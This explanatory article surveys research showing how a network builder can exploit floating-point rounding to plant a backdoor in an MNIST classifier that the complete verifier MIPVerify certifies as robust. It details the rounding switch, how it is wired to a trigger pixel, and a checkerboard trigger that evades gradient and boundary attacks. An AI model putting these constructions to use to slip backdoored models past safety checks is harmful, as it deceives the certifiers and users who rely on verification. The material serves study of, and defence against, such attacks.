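# Backdoored neural networks that complete verifiers certify as robust

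## What a complete verifier promises, and about which network

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that even accurate networks can return a different label when someone alters the input very slightly, sometimes by too little for a person to see. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that no alteration below a stated size changes the label a given network returns for a given input. A complete verifier is a program meant to decide every such case, either by proving that the input is robust or by producing a counterexample, an altered input that the network labels differently.

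The proofs are about real numbers, but computers round. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that the builder of a network can use this difference to hide a backdoor, a concealed behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. They added one to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the complete verifier MIPVerify returned the same result as for the clean network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, later built backdoors whose trigger is a property of the computer that runs the network, such as its number format. How far these results count against a verifier depends on what a verdict of "robust" means.

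### The robustness query

Most of this work concerns ReLU classifiers. Each layer of such a network multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0), to every entry of the result. The last layer skips the ReLU and gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Because the ReLU is piecewise linear, the whole network f is too. The input space divides into polyhedra, and f is linear on each of them. Networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid lack this structure, and the encoding described below does not cover them.

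Fix an input x with label λ, and a radius ε. For images the usual measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), so an altered image x′ is admissible if no pixel has moved by more than ε and every pixel still lies between 0 and 1. The network is locally robust at x if every admissible x′ has the label λ. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, the work that introduced MIPVerify, turn this into a search for an x′ that meets two conditions at once:

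x′ is admissible, and f_λ(x′) < max f_μ(x′) over all classes μ ≠ λ.

Any x′ that satisfies both conditions is a counterexample. The network is robust at x if and only if the pair of conditions is infeasible, meaning that no such x′ exists, so deciding feasibility also decides robustness.

The percentages of non-robust images in this literature depend on how a paper defines λ. Tjeng and colleagues, and later Zombori and colleagues, take λ to be the true label, so an image that the network misclassifies without any alteration counts as non-robust. Szász and colleagues take λ to be the network's own prediction. For one classifier of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues found counterexamples at ε = 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images and certified the rest. That classifier labels 98.11% of the test set correctly, so nearly 1.9 of the 4.38 percentage points come from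 unaltered images it misclassifies.

### Encoding a ReLU with one binary variable

Everything in the query is linear except the ReLUs. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is optimisation over linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it can express a ReLU exactly. Take a unit with input z and output y = max(z, 0), and suppose that z always lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If u ≤ 0 the output is always zero, and if l ≥ 0 the output always equals z, so neither case needs any special treatment. Otherwise the encoding introduces a binary variable a and the constraints

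y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}.

With a = 1, the second and fourth constraints become y ≥ z and y ≤ z, which force y = z, and the first then requires z to be non-negative. With a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires z to be at most zero. The two settings of a therefore reproduce exactly the two pieces of the ReLU. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) likewise notes that the formulation of the whole network always gives the same output as the network for the same input, but needs one binary variable per hidden unit. The bounds l and u come from propagating the admissible input range through the layers, and MIPVerify does a lot of computation to tighten them before the main solve.

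*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the method with a toy network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden units, which receive x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. The network's output is minus the sum of the hidden units' outputs, and the task is to prove that it always exceeds −5. Both hidden inputs range from −4 to 4, so each unit needs a binary variable, which gives four cases. If the first unit is on and the second is off, x₁ + x₂ is non-negative and the output is −(x₁ + x₂), which is at least −4. The reverse case gives the same bound. If both are on or both are off, x₁ + x₂ must be 0, so the output is 0. The output is therefore at least −4 in every case, and the property holds with a margin of 1.

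The same method works in principle for larger networks. Each assignment of zeros and ones leaves an ordinary linear program, and there are finitely many assignments, so a solver that checked them all would always reach an answer. But the number of assignments doubles with each undecided unit, and the general problem is NP-hard, so practical solvers use branch and bound to minimise the gap between the score of λ and the best rival score. They split the problem into smaller ones (for instance by fixing one ReLU as on or off), compute a lower bound on the gap for each, and discard any subproblem whose bound is positive, because it cannot contain a counterexample. If no subproblems remain, the input is robust.

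Current verifiers mostly get their bounds from a relaxation. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes how they replace each undecided ReLU with a region between straight lines, which is easy to compute with but includes values the ReLU cannot produce, and recover completeness by splitting the problem into subproblems. According to *Fast and Complete* (2020), the overall procedure is sound as long as the bounding method is sound on every subproblem. One lower bound on the wrong side of zero can therefore make the solver miss a counterexample, because it never returns to a branch it has discarded.

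### Sound, complete, and methods that are neither

A verifier is sound if it never reports "robust" when a counterexample exists. Szász and colleagues define completeness as the converse, that the verifier reports "robust" for every input that is robust. But "complete verifier" usually refers to one that is meant to be both sound and complete, and so to decide every query correctly. Bunel and colleagues sort algorithms into unsound, incomplete and complete, and call an algorithm complete only if it gets every property right.

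An incomplete verifier saves time by leaving some queries undecided. It computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from admissible inputs, and usually many others. If the label λ has the highest score in every output in this set, the input is robust. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown", because the network may not be able to produce the outputs that violate robustness. Lipschitz-based certification, for example, computes a constant L that limits how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input moves, and certifies x whenever the gap at x exceeds L·ε. Because L has to hold over the whole input space, the test fails to certify many robust inputs. A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some queries undecided, but it can resolve more of them if given more time.

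Heuristic attacks instead follow gradients or random steps through the admissible region, looking for an x′ with the wrong label. Anyone can confirm a success by running the network on x′, but a failed search doesn't show that the network is robust. Tjeng and colleagues point to several published defences that seemed to work until someone tried a new class of attack. Under the definitions of Szász and colleagues, an attack search that answers "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, because it always gives that answer when none exists, but it is not sound, because it can miss one that does. A complete verifier's "robust" answer, by contrast, is supposed to prove that no counterexample exists. To pass off a bad network as a good one, a builder has to make the verifier give that answer when a counterexample does exist.

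### Rounding, and why the order of addition matters

Computers usually approximate real numbers with floating-point numbers. Each consists of a sign, a significand (the significant digits, in binary) and an exponent that places the binary point. The binary64 format, or double precision, stores 52 bits of the significand but has 53 significant bits, because the leading 1 is implicit. The binary32 format, or single precision, stores 23 bits and has 24 significant bits. After each operation, the processor rounds the exact result to the nearest representable number, choosing the one whose last bit is zero if there is a tie. Except for overflow and numbers extremely close to zero, each rounding introduces a relative error of at most 2^-53 in binary64 and 2^-24 in binary32.

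These errors are small relative to the numbers involved, but they can be large relative to the result if the large numbers later cancel. For example, evaluating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right in binary64 gives 0. Representable numbers from 2^53 to 2^54 are 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2 and is rounded to 2^53 under the tie rule. Subtracting 2^53 then leaves 0. In the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, the first two terms cancel exactly and the result is 1, which is also the answer in real arithmetic.

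Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, and the amount lost to rounding can be much larger than 1. Zombori and colleagues give the example of 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20, which comes to zero in binary64 because neighbouring numbers of that size are 16,384 apart. The result also depends on the format. Evaluated from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in binary32 and 1 in binary64. The letter ω stands for a weight so large that adding 1 to it has no effect. The smallest such power of two is 2^24 in binary32 and 2^53 in binary64.

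A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, often hundreds of terms, and the file that describes the network does not specify the order. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that ONNX, the exchange format that most verifiers read, leaves out this level of detail. In practice, they write, the order depends on how parallel hardware splits a sum among many workers and combines the parts as they arrive, which convolution algorithm a library chooses for the current load, and whether an optimiser fuses neighbouring layers into one. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, ran the same weights through five convolution routines available in PyTorch and found that the routines' errors usually differed, even at the output of the first layer.

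### Two networks with the same weights

One set of weights thus defines two networks. The real-arithmetic network is the function computed with exact arithmetic. The deployed network is the function a particular computer calculates, given its number format, summation order, software and hardware. Szász and colleagues write the first as f(x; θ) and the second as r(x; θ, E), where θ is the weights and E is everything in the computing environment that affects the arithmetic. If the order of addition varies from run to run, r(x; θ, E) is a set of possible outputs, and a proof of robustness for the deployed network has to cover all of them. A verifier can be sound for the real-arithmetic network and unsound for the deployed one, so any claim of soundness needs to specify which network is meant.

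Nearly all verifiers analyze the network as if it ran in real arithmetic. They also round in their own calculations, so many of them lack a firm guarantee even for that real-arithmetic network. MILP solvers typically work in floating point. Jia and Rinard ran MIPVerify with Gurobi, a commercial solver that uses double precision internally. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the other common engine of complete verifiers, could in principle model exact arithmetic, but Jia and Rinard report that those used for neural networks sacrifice exactness for speed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for certification, describes the same mismatch between real and floating-point arithmetic in Lipschitz-based certifiers and treats it as a problem the field is only now starting to address.

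A false certificate is a "robust" verdict for an input that has a counterexample within the stated radius when the network is run. Rounding can produce one in two ways. Rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic may give a wrong result for the real-arithmetic network. Or the verifier's result may be correct for the real-arithmetic network, but the deployed network behaves differently because of rounding. Exact arithmetic inside the verifier would fix only the first problem.

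In untampered networks, both faults seem to be confined to borderline cases. Jia and Rinard trained ordinary robust networks and darkened test images until MIPVerify's verdict was about to flip. Near that point, they found false certificates in 82 of 320 combinations of image and convolution routine. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes in exact rational arithmetic, which isolates the second fault. His search found counterexamples in binary32 at radii between roughly 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6, but none for unmodified test images at the usual radii. That certifier is incomplete and has some slack built in. Complete verifiers may do worse, because their analysis leaves no slack to absorb an error.

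### The builder and the honest verifier

An adversary who builds the network can make its rounding errors much larger. Murray took his MNIST network, added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and gave the next layer a bias that cancels it. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in binary32 the large numbers leave rounding errors when they cancel, and the gap between the real-arithmetic and binary32 networks grows by about six orders of magnitude. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray found false certificates for 24 of them, a lower bound because his search can miss some. The share is small, but these were ordinary test images at the standard radius, and he had only amplified rounding error, without designing any particular misbehaviour.

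In the threat model behind the backdoors, the builder chooses the architecture and every weight, none of which has to come from training. The verifier receives the true weights, runs as intended and reports its actual result. The builder does not tamper with the verifier or swap the network afterwards. Jia and Rinard also study a weaker adversary who can choose only the inputs to a fixed network. They consider the stronger adversary realistic because a firm might well use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source.

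The builder may also influence how the network is run. Zombori and colleagues assume that the verifier receives the structure and the weights, and that whoever ships the product can decide the rest, including the order of addition inside each neuron. The attacker in Szász and colleagues' work needs less control but more knowledge of the machine on which the network will run. Accordingly, the trigger may be a pattern in the input, which an accomplice can supply at will, or a property of the machine, in which case the hidden behaviour appears without anyone changing the input.

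Zombori and colleagues expect that public authorities will certify AI systems against standard requirements, and that verifiers may be part of the procedure. A builder who can obtain false certificates could then win approval for an unsafe system with a backdoor, and users would have a reason to stop checking it for problems.

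## The switch: a neuron whose output disappears through rounding

Zombori and colleagues first present their attack on a network small enough to check by hand. It sorts a number between 0 and 1 into one of two classes, with the boundary at 0.5. MIPVerify wrongly reports that every input belongs to the same class. The error comes from one neuron, whose largest possible input is ω − ω + 1, where ω is a large number. In exact arithmetic that sum is 1, but a computer gets 0 if it adds the 1 before the two large terms cancel, because the 1 is lost to rounding.

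### The neurons one by one

The input passes through a chain of three ReLU neurons:

A = ReLU(x − 0.5)

B = ReLU(σA + 1)

C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1)

Neuron A outputs 0 until x reaches 0.5, and then its output rises with x. The weight σ is negative, so B starts at 1 and falls as A rises. Neuron C multiplies B by ω, subtracts ω and adds 1. While x is at most 0.5, B is exactly 1, so the two large terms cancel and C outputs 1. Once x passes 0.5, B drops below 1, and because ω is so large, even a tiny drop makes C's input negative, so C outputs 0.

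In exact arithmetic, C slopes from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/(|σ|ω), which is about 2 × 10^-17 for σ = −3 and ω = 2^54. Just above 0.5, neighbouring binary64 numbers are about 1.1 × 10^-16 apart, so no binary64 input lies on the slope.

The network then turns C into two scores, y₁ = C and y₂ = ReLU(1 − 2C). A threshold on y₁ would separate the classes, but MIPVerify requires one score per class, so Zombori and colleagues added y₂. The scores are 1 and 0 when C is 1, and 0 and 1 when C is 0. Inputs with y₁ ≥ y₂ can be called the hidden class, because MIPVerify misses them, and inputs with y₁ < y₂ the visible class. Each class covers half of the input range.

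### What σ and the constant input are for

Zombori and colleagues require σ to be below −2 so that B takes every value from 0 to 1. A is at most 0.5, which it reaches at x = 1, so B's smallest input is 1 + σ/2, which is negative only if σ is below −2. With σ = −3, for example, B reaches zero at x ≈ 0.83 and stays at zero as x increases to 1.

The boundary between the classes doesn't depend on this condition. With σ = −1, B would fall only to 0.5, but C's input at x = 1 would still be 1 − ω/2, a huge negative number. The condition does change the problem the verifier has to solve. B needs a binary variable if σ is below −2, but not if σ is between −2 and 0, because B's input is then always positive.

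C needs the constant input because a bias is stored as a single number. The simplest way to write C would be ReLU(ωB + b) with b = 1 − ω, but binary64 has no number equal to 1 − 2^54. The computer would round it to −2^54 when saving the network, so the 1 would be lost before anyone ran or verified the network. The builder therefore has to keep −ω and 1 separate until C adds them. An extra neuron with an input of zero and a bias of 1 always outputs 1, whatever x is. A connection with weight −ω carries this output to C, and C's own bias supplies the 1.

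Weights of this size are highly unusual, and a neuron whose input never changes is suspicious too. Zombori and colleagues call the simple network "painfully obvious to spot" and then disguise it, mainly by spreading ω over many layers.

### The same sum in two orders

Suppose σ = −3, ω = 2^54 and every operation rounds to binary64. At x = 0.25, A receives −0.25 and outputs 0, so B outputs 1. Neuron C then has 2^54, −2^54 and 1 to add.

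If the bias comes last, the large terms cancel to 0, and adding 1 gives 1 without any rounding. C outputs 1, the scores are y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, and x = 0.25 is in the hidden class.

If the computer adds the 1 before subtracting 2^54, it has to represent 2^54 + 1. Binary64 numbers just above 2^54 are 4 apart, so it rounds the sum back to 2^54. Subtracting 2^54 then leaves 0, so C outputs 0. The scores are y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1, and the same input is now in the visible class.

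At x = 0.75 the order makes no difference. A outputs 0.25, B outputs −0.75 + 1 = 0.25, and ωB is 2^52. The exact input to C is 2^52 − 2^54 + 1, which is about −1.35 × 10^16. The computer loses the 1 in either order, but the sum is so far below zero that C outputs 0 anyway.

| | x = 0.25, bias last | x = 0.25, bias earlier | x = 0.75, bias last | x = 0.75, bias earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
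| B | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ωB | 2^54 | 2^54 | 2^52 | 2^52 |
| Total after two terms | 0 | 2^54 | −3 · 2^52 | 2^52 + 1 |
| Input to C | 1 | 0 | −3 · 2^52 | −3 · 2^52 |
| y₁ = C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Class | hidden | visible | visible | visible |

The result at x = 0.25 holds for every x up to 0.5, because A is 0 and B is 1 for all of them. Adding the 1 too early therefore makes C always 0, so the network puts every input in the visible class.

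The computer could also start with −ω, add the 1, and add ωB last. With ω = 2^54, the 1 is still lost, because −2^54 + 1 lies exactly halfway between two binary64 numbers and the tie rule rounds it to −2^54. With ω = 2^53, the 1 would be kept, because −2^53 + 1 is a binary64 number. Between these two powers of two, the outcome is harder to predict. For ω = 2^53 + 2, the tie rule rounds ω + 1 up to ω + 2, and subtracting ω leaves 2, so C is positive and the hidden class remains. Zombori and colleagues likewise give 2^53 as the point beyond which the rounding error is possible, but warn that values below 2^54 do not guarantee that the attack works.

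### Where the hidden class exists

In real arithmetic, C outputs 1 for every x up to 0.5, so the real-arithmetic network produces both classes. If the software adds the bias last, the deployed network also produces both classes, and only the verifier's arithmetic loses the hidden one. With σ = −3 and ω = 2^54, the real-arithmetic and deployed networks give the same value of C for every binary64 input between 0 and 1.

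The rounding error occurs while the verifier is checking the network, which itself behaves exactly as its weights define. The false certificate therefore comes from the verifier's own calculations, and MIPVerify is unsound even for the real-arithmetic network. The later backdoors triggered by the machine work the other way, because their hidden behaviour appears only in the deployed network.

The number format of the deployed network hardly matters either. If the network runs in binary32 and the verifier in binary64, the weight 2^54 is still stored exactly, because it is a power of two. The large terms still cancel to 0 when x is at most 0.5, and the bias still brings the sum to 1. The attack also works when both use the same format, as Zombori and colleagues assume, because it relies only on a difference in the order of addition.

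### Two positions, with nothing in between

Zombori and colleagues describe the construction as a switch with two very distinct positions, and whether the rounding error occurs determines its position. They stress that they are not trying to push the network over a decision boundary with a small error.

The attack by Jia and Rinard on untampered networks does depend on a small push. For each of their darkened images, they use the verifier to find the altered version on which the correct label has almost no lead over its best rival. They then add random noise of at most 2 × 10^-7 to small patches of the image and keep any change that shrinks the lead, hoping accumulated rounding errors will turn it negative. This worked in all 35 cases where the initial lead was below 8.3 × 10^-7 (it was already negative in 18 of them). The largest lead they overcame was 3.2 × 10^-4. They had to search separately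 for each convolution routine.

The switch doesn't need this kind of search. At x = 0.25, the visible class trails by 1 in the deployed network and leads by 1 in the verifier's arithmetic. This difference of 2 is the same at every point from 0 to 0.5, and it is more than 6,000 times the largest lead Jia and Rinard overcame. The error is this large because rounding removes C's entire bias, which is the only thing that makes C positive.

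A safety margin therefore doesn't protect against the switch. Jia and Rinard consider two such margins tempting but insufficient: verifying a slightly larger radius than the one to be certified, and accepting only verdicts with a minimum lead. Checking a larger radius doesn't help because there are no counterexamples at any distance in the verifier's arithmetic. A minimum lead doesn't help either. The verifier computes a lead of 1 for the visible class everywhere, whether or not that class is correct, so any threshold accepts all of these inputs or none. Jia and Rinard also point out that a builder may be able to scale a network's scores arbitrarily.

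### The test with three solvers

According to its documentation, MIPVerify works with any solver supported by JuMP, a modelling package for the programming language Julia. Zombori and colleagues tried two commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, and an open-source one, GLPK. They drew 500 random values of σ between −15 and −2 and combined each with 17 values of ω, the powers of two from 2^54 to 2^70, which gave 8,500 versions of the simple network for each solver.

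For each version, they asked whether the input x = 0.75 has a counterexample within a radius of 1. This radius covers the whole input range, since all valid inputs lie between 0 and 1. The correct answer is yes, because every x up to 0.5 is in the other class, and the nearest of these is 0.25 away.

All three solvers reported that the problem was infeasible for every combination of σ and ω. MIPVerify therefore returned a false certificate all 25,500 times, each time for the largest meaningful radius for this input range.

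The network is too small for time limits or an overwhelming number of cases to explain the wrong answer. Only A, B, C and the ReLU that produces y₂ can switch between their two pieces, so there are at most 16 cases to examine. All inputs up to 0.5 fall into the case where A is off, B and C are on, and the last ReLU is off. There the solver only has to work out that ω − ω + 1 is positive. A bug in one product is also an unlikely explanation, since three separate solvers gave the same wrong answer. They do share a weakness, because all three calculate in floating point.

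The experiment does not show what happens inside the solvers. Commercial solvers rearrange a problem with many heuristics, most of them proprietary, and Zombori and colleagues say it is hard to control how the network's additions are translated into the solver's operations. They could not choose the order in which Gurobi would add C's three terms, so they made ω so large that the 1 would be lost unless the bias was added last. The tests also start at 2^54, where that loss is guaranteed, so they do not show how the solvers handle somewhat smaller weights. The tests used Gurobi 9.0.2, CPLEX 12.10 and GLPK 4.64.

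### What the builder has to control

The attack works only if the deployed network adds the bias last. Zombori and colleagues state this assumption, which depends on the builder controlling how the product runs the network.

It is a substantial assumption, because C adds three terms, and of the three ways to choose which two to add first, only starting with ωB and −ω keeps the 1. Software that starts its running total at the bias and then adds the weighted inputs would compute 1 + 2^54 − 2^54 and get 0. The hidden class would then be missing from the deployed network too, and the verifier's "robust" verdict would be correct for that network, but only by accident.

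The same fact can mislead anyone who tests the network by running it. In software that adds the bias last, a single run at x = 0.25 disproves the certificate. An inspector whose software adds the bias earlier would see the visible class at every input and agree with the verifier, even though the product sold to customers still produced both classes.

Zombori and colleagues conjecture that a builder could similarly exploit any fixed order of addition, or any fixed algorithm for choosing the order. They don't prove or test this, but a simple case makes it plausible. Suppose the software always adds the bias first and then the weighted inputs in the order the network lists them. The builder could give C a bias of zero and supply the 1 through an additional connection from the constant neuron, listed after the two large terms. The deployed network would again add the 1 last. The verifier would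 receive the same three terms as before, and its solver could still add them in an order that loses the 1.

The conjecture does not cover software whose order of addition changes from run to run. There, the switch could change position between runs, even with the same input. The builder could no longer rely on the hidden behaviour, but a "robust" verdict would still be wrong for every run in which the large terms cancelled first.

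## Building the switch into a working image classifier

On its own, the switch only sorts numbers into two classes. Zombori and colleagues turn it into a backdoor by connecting its input to one pixel of an image and its output to the class scores of an existing digit classifier, the host network. The classifier then works normally unless that pixel becomes slightly brighter, in which case it gives a different digit.

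### The host network

The host classifies MNIST images, which are 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 for the black background to 1 for white. It has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, a layer of 100 units, and an output layer with ten scores, one per digit. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 4 × 4, that is applied at evenly spaced positions across a layer's input. The first layer applies each filter at 14 × 14 positions and the second at 7 × 7. Each filter has one ReLU per position, so with the 100 units the network has 4,804 ReLUs.

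The training method comes from Wong and Kolter (2017), *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. It makes a network robust to alterations of up to 0.1 per pixel and guarantees an upper bound on the adversarial error, the percentage of test images that are misclassified or can be altered within that radius so that they are. For this network, the bound is 5.8%. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact value, 4.38%, with MIPVerify, and found a lower bound of 4.11% with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack.

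### From the pixel to the switch

The trigger is the top-left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST image. The backdoor activates when this pixel reaches 0.05, a grey level of about 13 out of 255, which is hard to tell from black.

In the small network of the previous section, neuron A output 0 below the threshold and C was therefore 1 there. The backdoor needs the opposite, because C should be 1 only when the pixel is bright enough. Zombori and colleagues therefore change A's weight and bias. If p is the value of the top-left pixel, the chain becomes

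A = ReLU(1 − 20p)

B = ReLU(1 − 2A)

C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1), with ω = 10^17.

For an unaltered image, p is 0 and A is 1. B's input is then −1, so B is 0, and C receives roughly −10^17 and outputs 0. At p = 0.05, A's input is exactly 0, so A is 0 and B is 1. The two large terms in C cancel, and C outputs 1 if the computer adds the 1 last, as before.

C stays at 0 between these two values and changes to 1 only at the threshold. At p = 0.03, for example, A is 0.4 and B is 0.2, so C's input is about −8 × 10^16.

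These neurons have to fit into a convolutional network, where a filter computes the same function at every position. Zombori and colleagues add one filter to the first layer for A and two to the second layer, one for B and one for the constant input that C needs. The constant comes from a filter with all-zero weights and a bias of 1. The three new filters together produce 294 values, but C depends on only three of them. C joins the layer of 100 units and has non-zero weights on only two of its inputs. All weights connecting the new neurons to the original ones are zero, so the host's own scores do not change.

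### Two copies of the scores

The switch ends in the same two outputs as before, y₁ = C and y₂ = ReLU(1 − 2C), now alongside the host's ten scores. One output is always 1 and the other is 0. Zombori and colleagues add two layers after the host's last layer that use these outputs to choose between two versions of the scores.

The first new layer has 20 units. Ten copy the host's scores, and the other ten hold the same scores shifted by one position, so that the score for 7 appears in the place for 8 and the score for 9 in the place for 0. Copying needs only weights of 1 and biases of 0. The output y₁ connects to the ten units of the plain copy with a weight of −2000, and y₂ connects to the ten units of the shifted copy with the same weight. Whichever output is 1 subtracts 2000 from every score in its copy, which makes all ten inputs negative, so the ReLU sets them to 0. The second new layer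 adds the two copies position by position, and since one is all zeros, the sum equals the other.

This works only if every score lies between 0 and 2000. The host's raw scores can be negative, and they now pass through ReLUs that would replace negative values with 0. Zombori and colleagues measured the scores, found that their absolute value was always below 1000, and added 1000 to each bias in the layer that produces them. Adding the same constant to all ten scores changes neither their ranking nor the probabilities that the network finally reports, which depend only on the differences between scores. A builder who wanted a proven bound could compute one from the weights and choose larger constants.

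For example, suppose the host correctly labels an image of a 7, with a raw score of 12 for that digit. The new bias raises the score to 1012. Without the trigger, y₂ is 1 and the shifted copy of this score becomes 1012 − 2000 = −988, which the ReLU turns into 0. The plain copy keeps its score, so the label is 7. At p = 0.05, y₁ is 1 and the plain copy becomes 0 instead. The score of 1012 is now in the place for 8, so the network outputs 8. The last column of the table shows the result for the same altered image when rounding removes the 1 in C.

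| | p = 0 | p = 0.03 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.05, the 1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Input to C | about −10^17 | about −8 × 10^16 | 1 | 0 |
| y₁ = C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Surviving copy | plain | plain | shifted | plain |
| Label for the 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Zombori and colleagues call the shift an ad hoc example and write that the backdoor could trigger any behaviour. The construction allows this because the suppression works on any ten numbers between 0 and 2000. If the second set of units had a bias of 1000 for the digit 3, a bias of zero for the other digits, and no connection to the host's scores, the triggered network would classify every image as a 3. The builder could also feed those units the scores of a second classifier placed beside the host.

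### Why the true figure is 100%

Zombori and colleagues ran MIPVerify with the Gurobi solver on the backdoored network, using all 10,000 MNIST test images and a radius of 0.1. The verifier reported an adversarial error of 4.38%, the same as for the clean host, although the correct figure is 100%.

Every test image has a counterexample, whether or not the host classifies it correctly. Raising the image's top-left pixel from 0 to 0.05 turns the backdoor on, and this change is only half the permitted radius. If the host alone would label the altered image i, the backdoored network labels it i + 1 (or 0 if i is 9). Lowering the pixel slightly, to just below the threshold, turns the backdoor off. The host's scores hardly change, so its label is still i, and the whole network now outputs i too. Both altered images are within the permitted radius but get different labels, so at least one of the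 labels is wrong.

Zombori's doctoral thesis, *Development and Application of Global Optimization Methods* (2025), gives the count behind the percentage. MIPVerify found 438 of the 10,000 images to be non-robust, and the remaining 9,562 verdicts are false certificates. Zombori also ran the network to confirm that the backdoor worked. Its outputs were the same as the host's on the unaltered test images, and the scores shifted in every case when he raised the top-left pixel past the threshold.

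The last column of the table explains why the verifier computes the same adversarial error for the backdoored network as for the clean one. If the 1 is always lost, C is 0 for every value of the pixel, y₂ is always 1, and the shifted copy never contributes to the output. Only the host network remains, so the verifier computes the host's adversarial error. An inspector who compared this result with the published one would find no difference. Ordinary accuracy testing would not reveal the backdoor either, because no test image contains the trigger and both networks score the same.

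The threshold of 0.05 matters because it puts the trigger inside the radius of 0.1 that the certificate covers. Had Zombori and colleagues set it at 0.2, a verdict of "robust at radius 0.1" could have been correct, because no image within that radius would have contained the trigger. A builder can always hide a backdoor from a robustness check without rounding error by choosing a trigger larger than the radius, such as a bright patch in one corner. Rounding error lets the builder hide a trigger that lies within the radius.

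### Searching for the backdoor by attack

The backdoor is much easier to find by running the network. Half of all admissible images contain the trigger, because the top-left pixel may take any value from 0 to 0.1 and the backdoor is active from 0.05 up. If an inspector tried ten uniformly random perturbations of a test image within the radius, the chance of never activating the backdoor would be about one in a thousand. The clean host is robust on most test images, so the changed labels would stand out.

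Zombori and colleagues tried two more refined attacks. One of them, PGD, starts near the original image and repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping them within the radius. With 40 steps, it found counterexamples for more than 30% of the inputs. It found them by following the host's gradient, since C is flat on either side of the threshold and a small change in the pixel normally has no effect on the switch's output. The host's error depends slightly on the top-left pixel. If that error grows as the pixel gets brighter, PGD raises the pixel and happens to cross the threshold. If the error shrinks instead, the pixel stays at 0 and PGD misses the trigger.

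The second attack, usually called the Brendel-Bethge attack, succeeded on more than 90% of inputs. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. The attack begins with an image that the network already labels differently, often far from the original, and moves along the boundary between the two labels towards the original. Zombori and colleagues started it from random points. If each pixel of a random starting image is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the top-left pixel exceeds 0.05 in 95% of cases. The attack then begins with the backdoor already active and only has to bring the rest of the image towards the original.

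An attack's success rate cannot exceed the true adversarial error, which a complete verifier is supposed to report exactly. On the clean networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that MIPVerify produced a counterexample for every image on which PGD had succeeded, and for some that PGD had missed. On the backdoored network, PGD succeeded on more than 30% of inputs, while MIPVerify reported an adversarial error of 4.38%. The two figures cannot both be right, and running the network on the images that PGD found would expose the false certificates.

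An attack can contradict the verifier because it runs the network and does not depend on the solver's arithmetic. However, the attack, like any test that runs the network, must use the same summation order as the deployed network.

### A trigger that the attacks miss

The builder can defeat both attacks by using more pixels. Zombori and colleagues replaced the single pixel with the 3 × 3 area in the top-left corner and required about half of these pixels to be above 0.05 and the others below it, in what Zombori's thesis describes as a checkerboard pattern. The success rates of PGD and Brendel-Bethge fell to those on the clean host, below 3% for both. (The host's 4.11% and 4.38% are higher because they also count images that it misclassifies unaltered.)

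The switch needs little modification. Each of the nine pixels can get its own version of A. For a pixel p that should be bright, this is ReLU(1 − 20p), which is 0 when p is at least 0.05. For a pixel that should stay dark, it is ReLU(20p − 1), which is 0 when p is at most 0.05. If B subtracts twice the sum of all nine outputs from 1, it equals 1 only when the whole pattern is present. Neuron C and the sum that loses its 1 to rounding stay the same. The verifier should therefore miss this backdoor too, although Zombori and colleagues report only the attack results for it. The trigger is still within 0.05 of any image whose corner is black.

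PGD now fails because it would find the pattern only if the host's gradient pointed upwards for exactly the right pixels. Brendel-Bethge fails because its random starting images almost never contain the pattern. With pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a checkerboard of five bright and four dark pixels appears in about one image in 200,000, since each dark pixel has a 5% chance of being dark enough.

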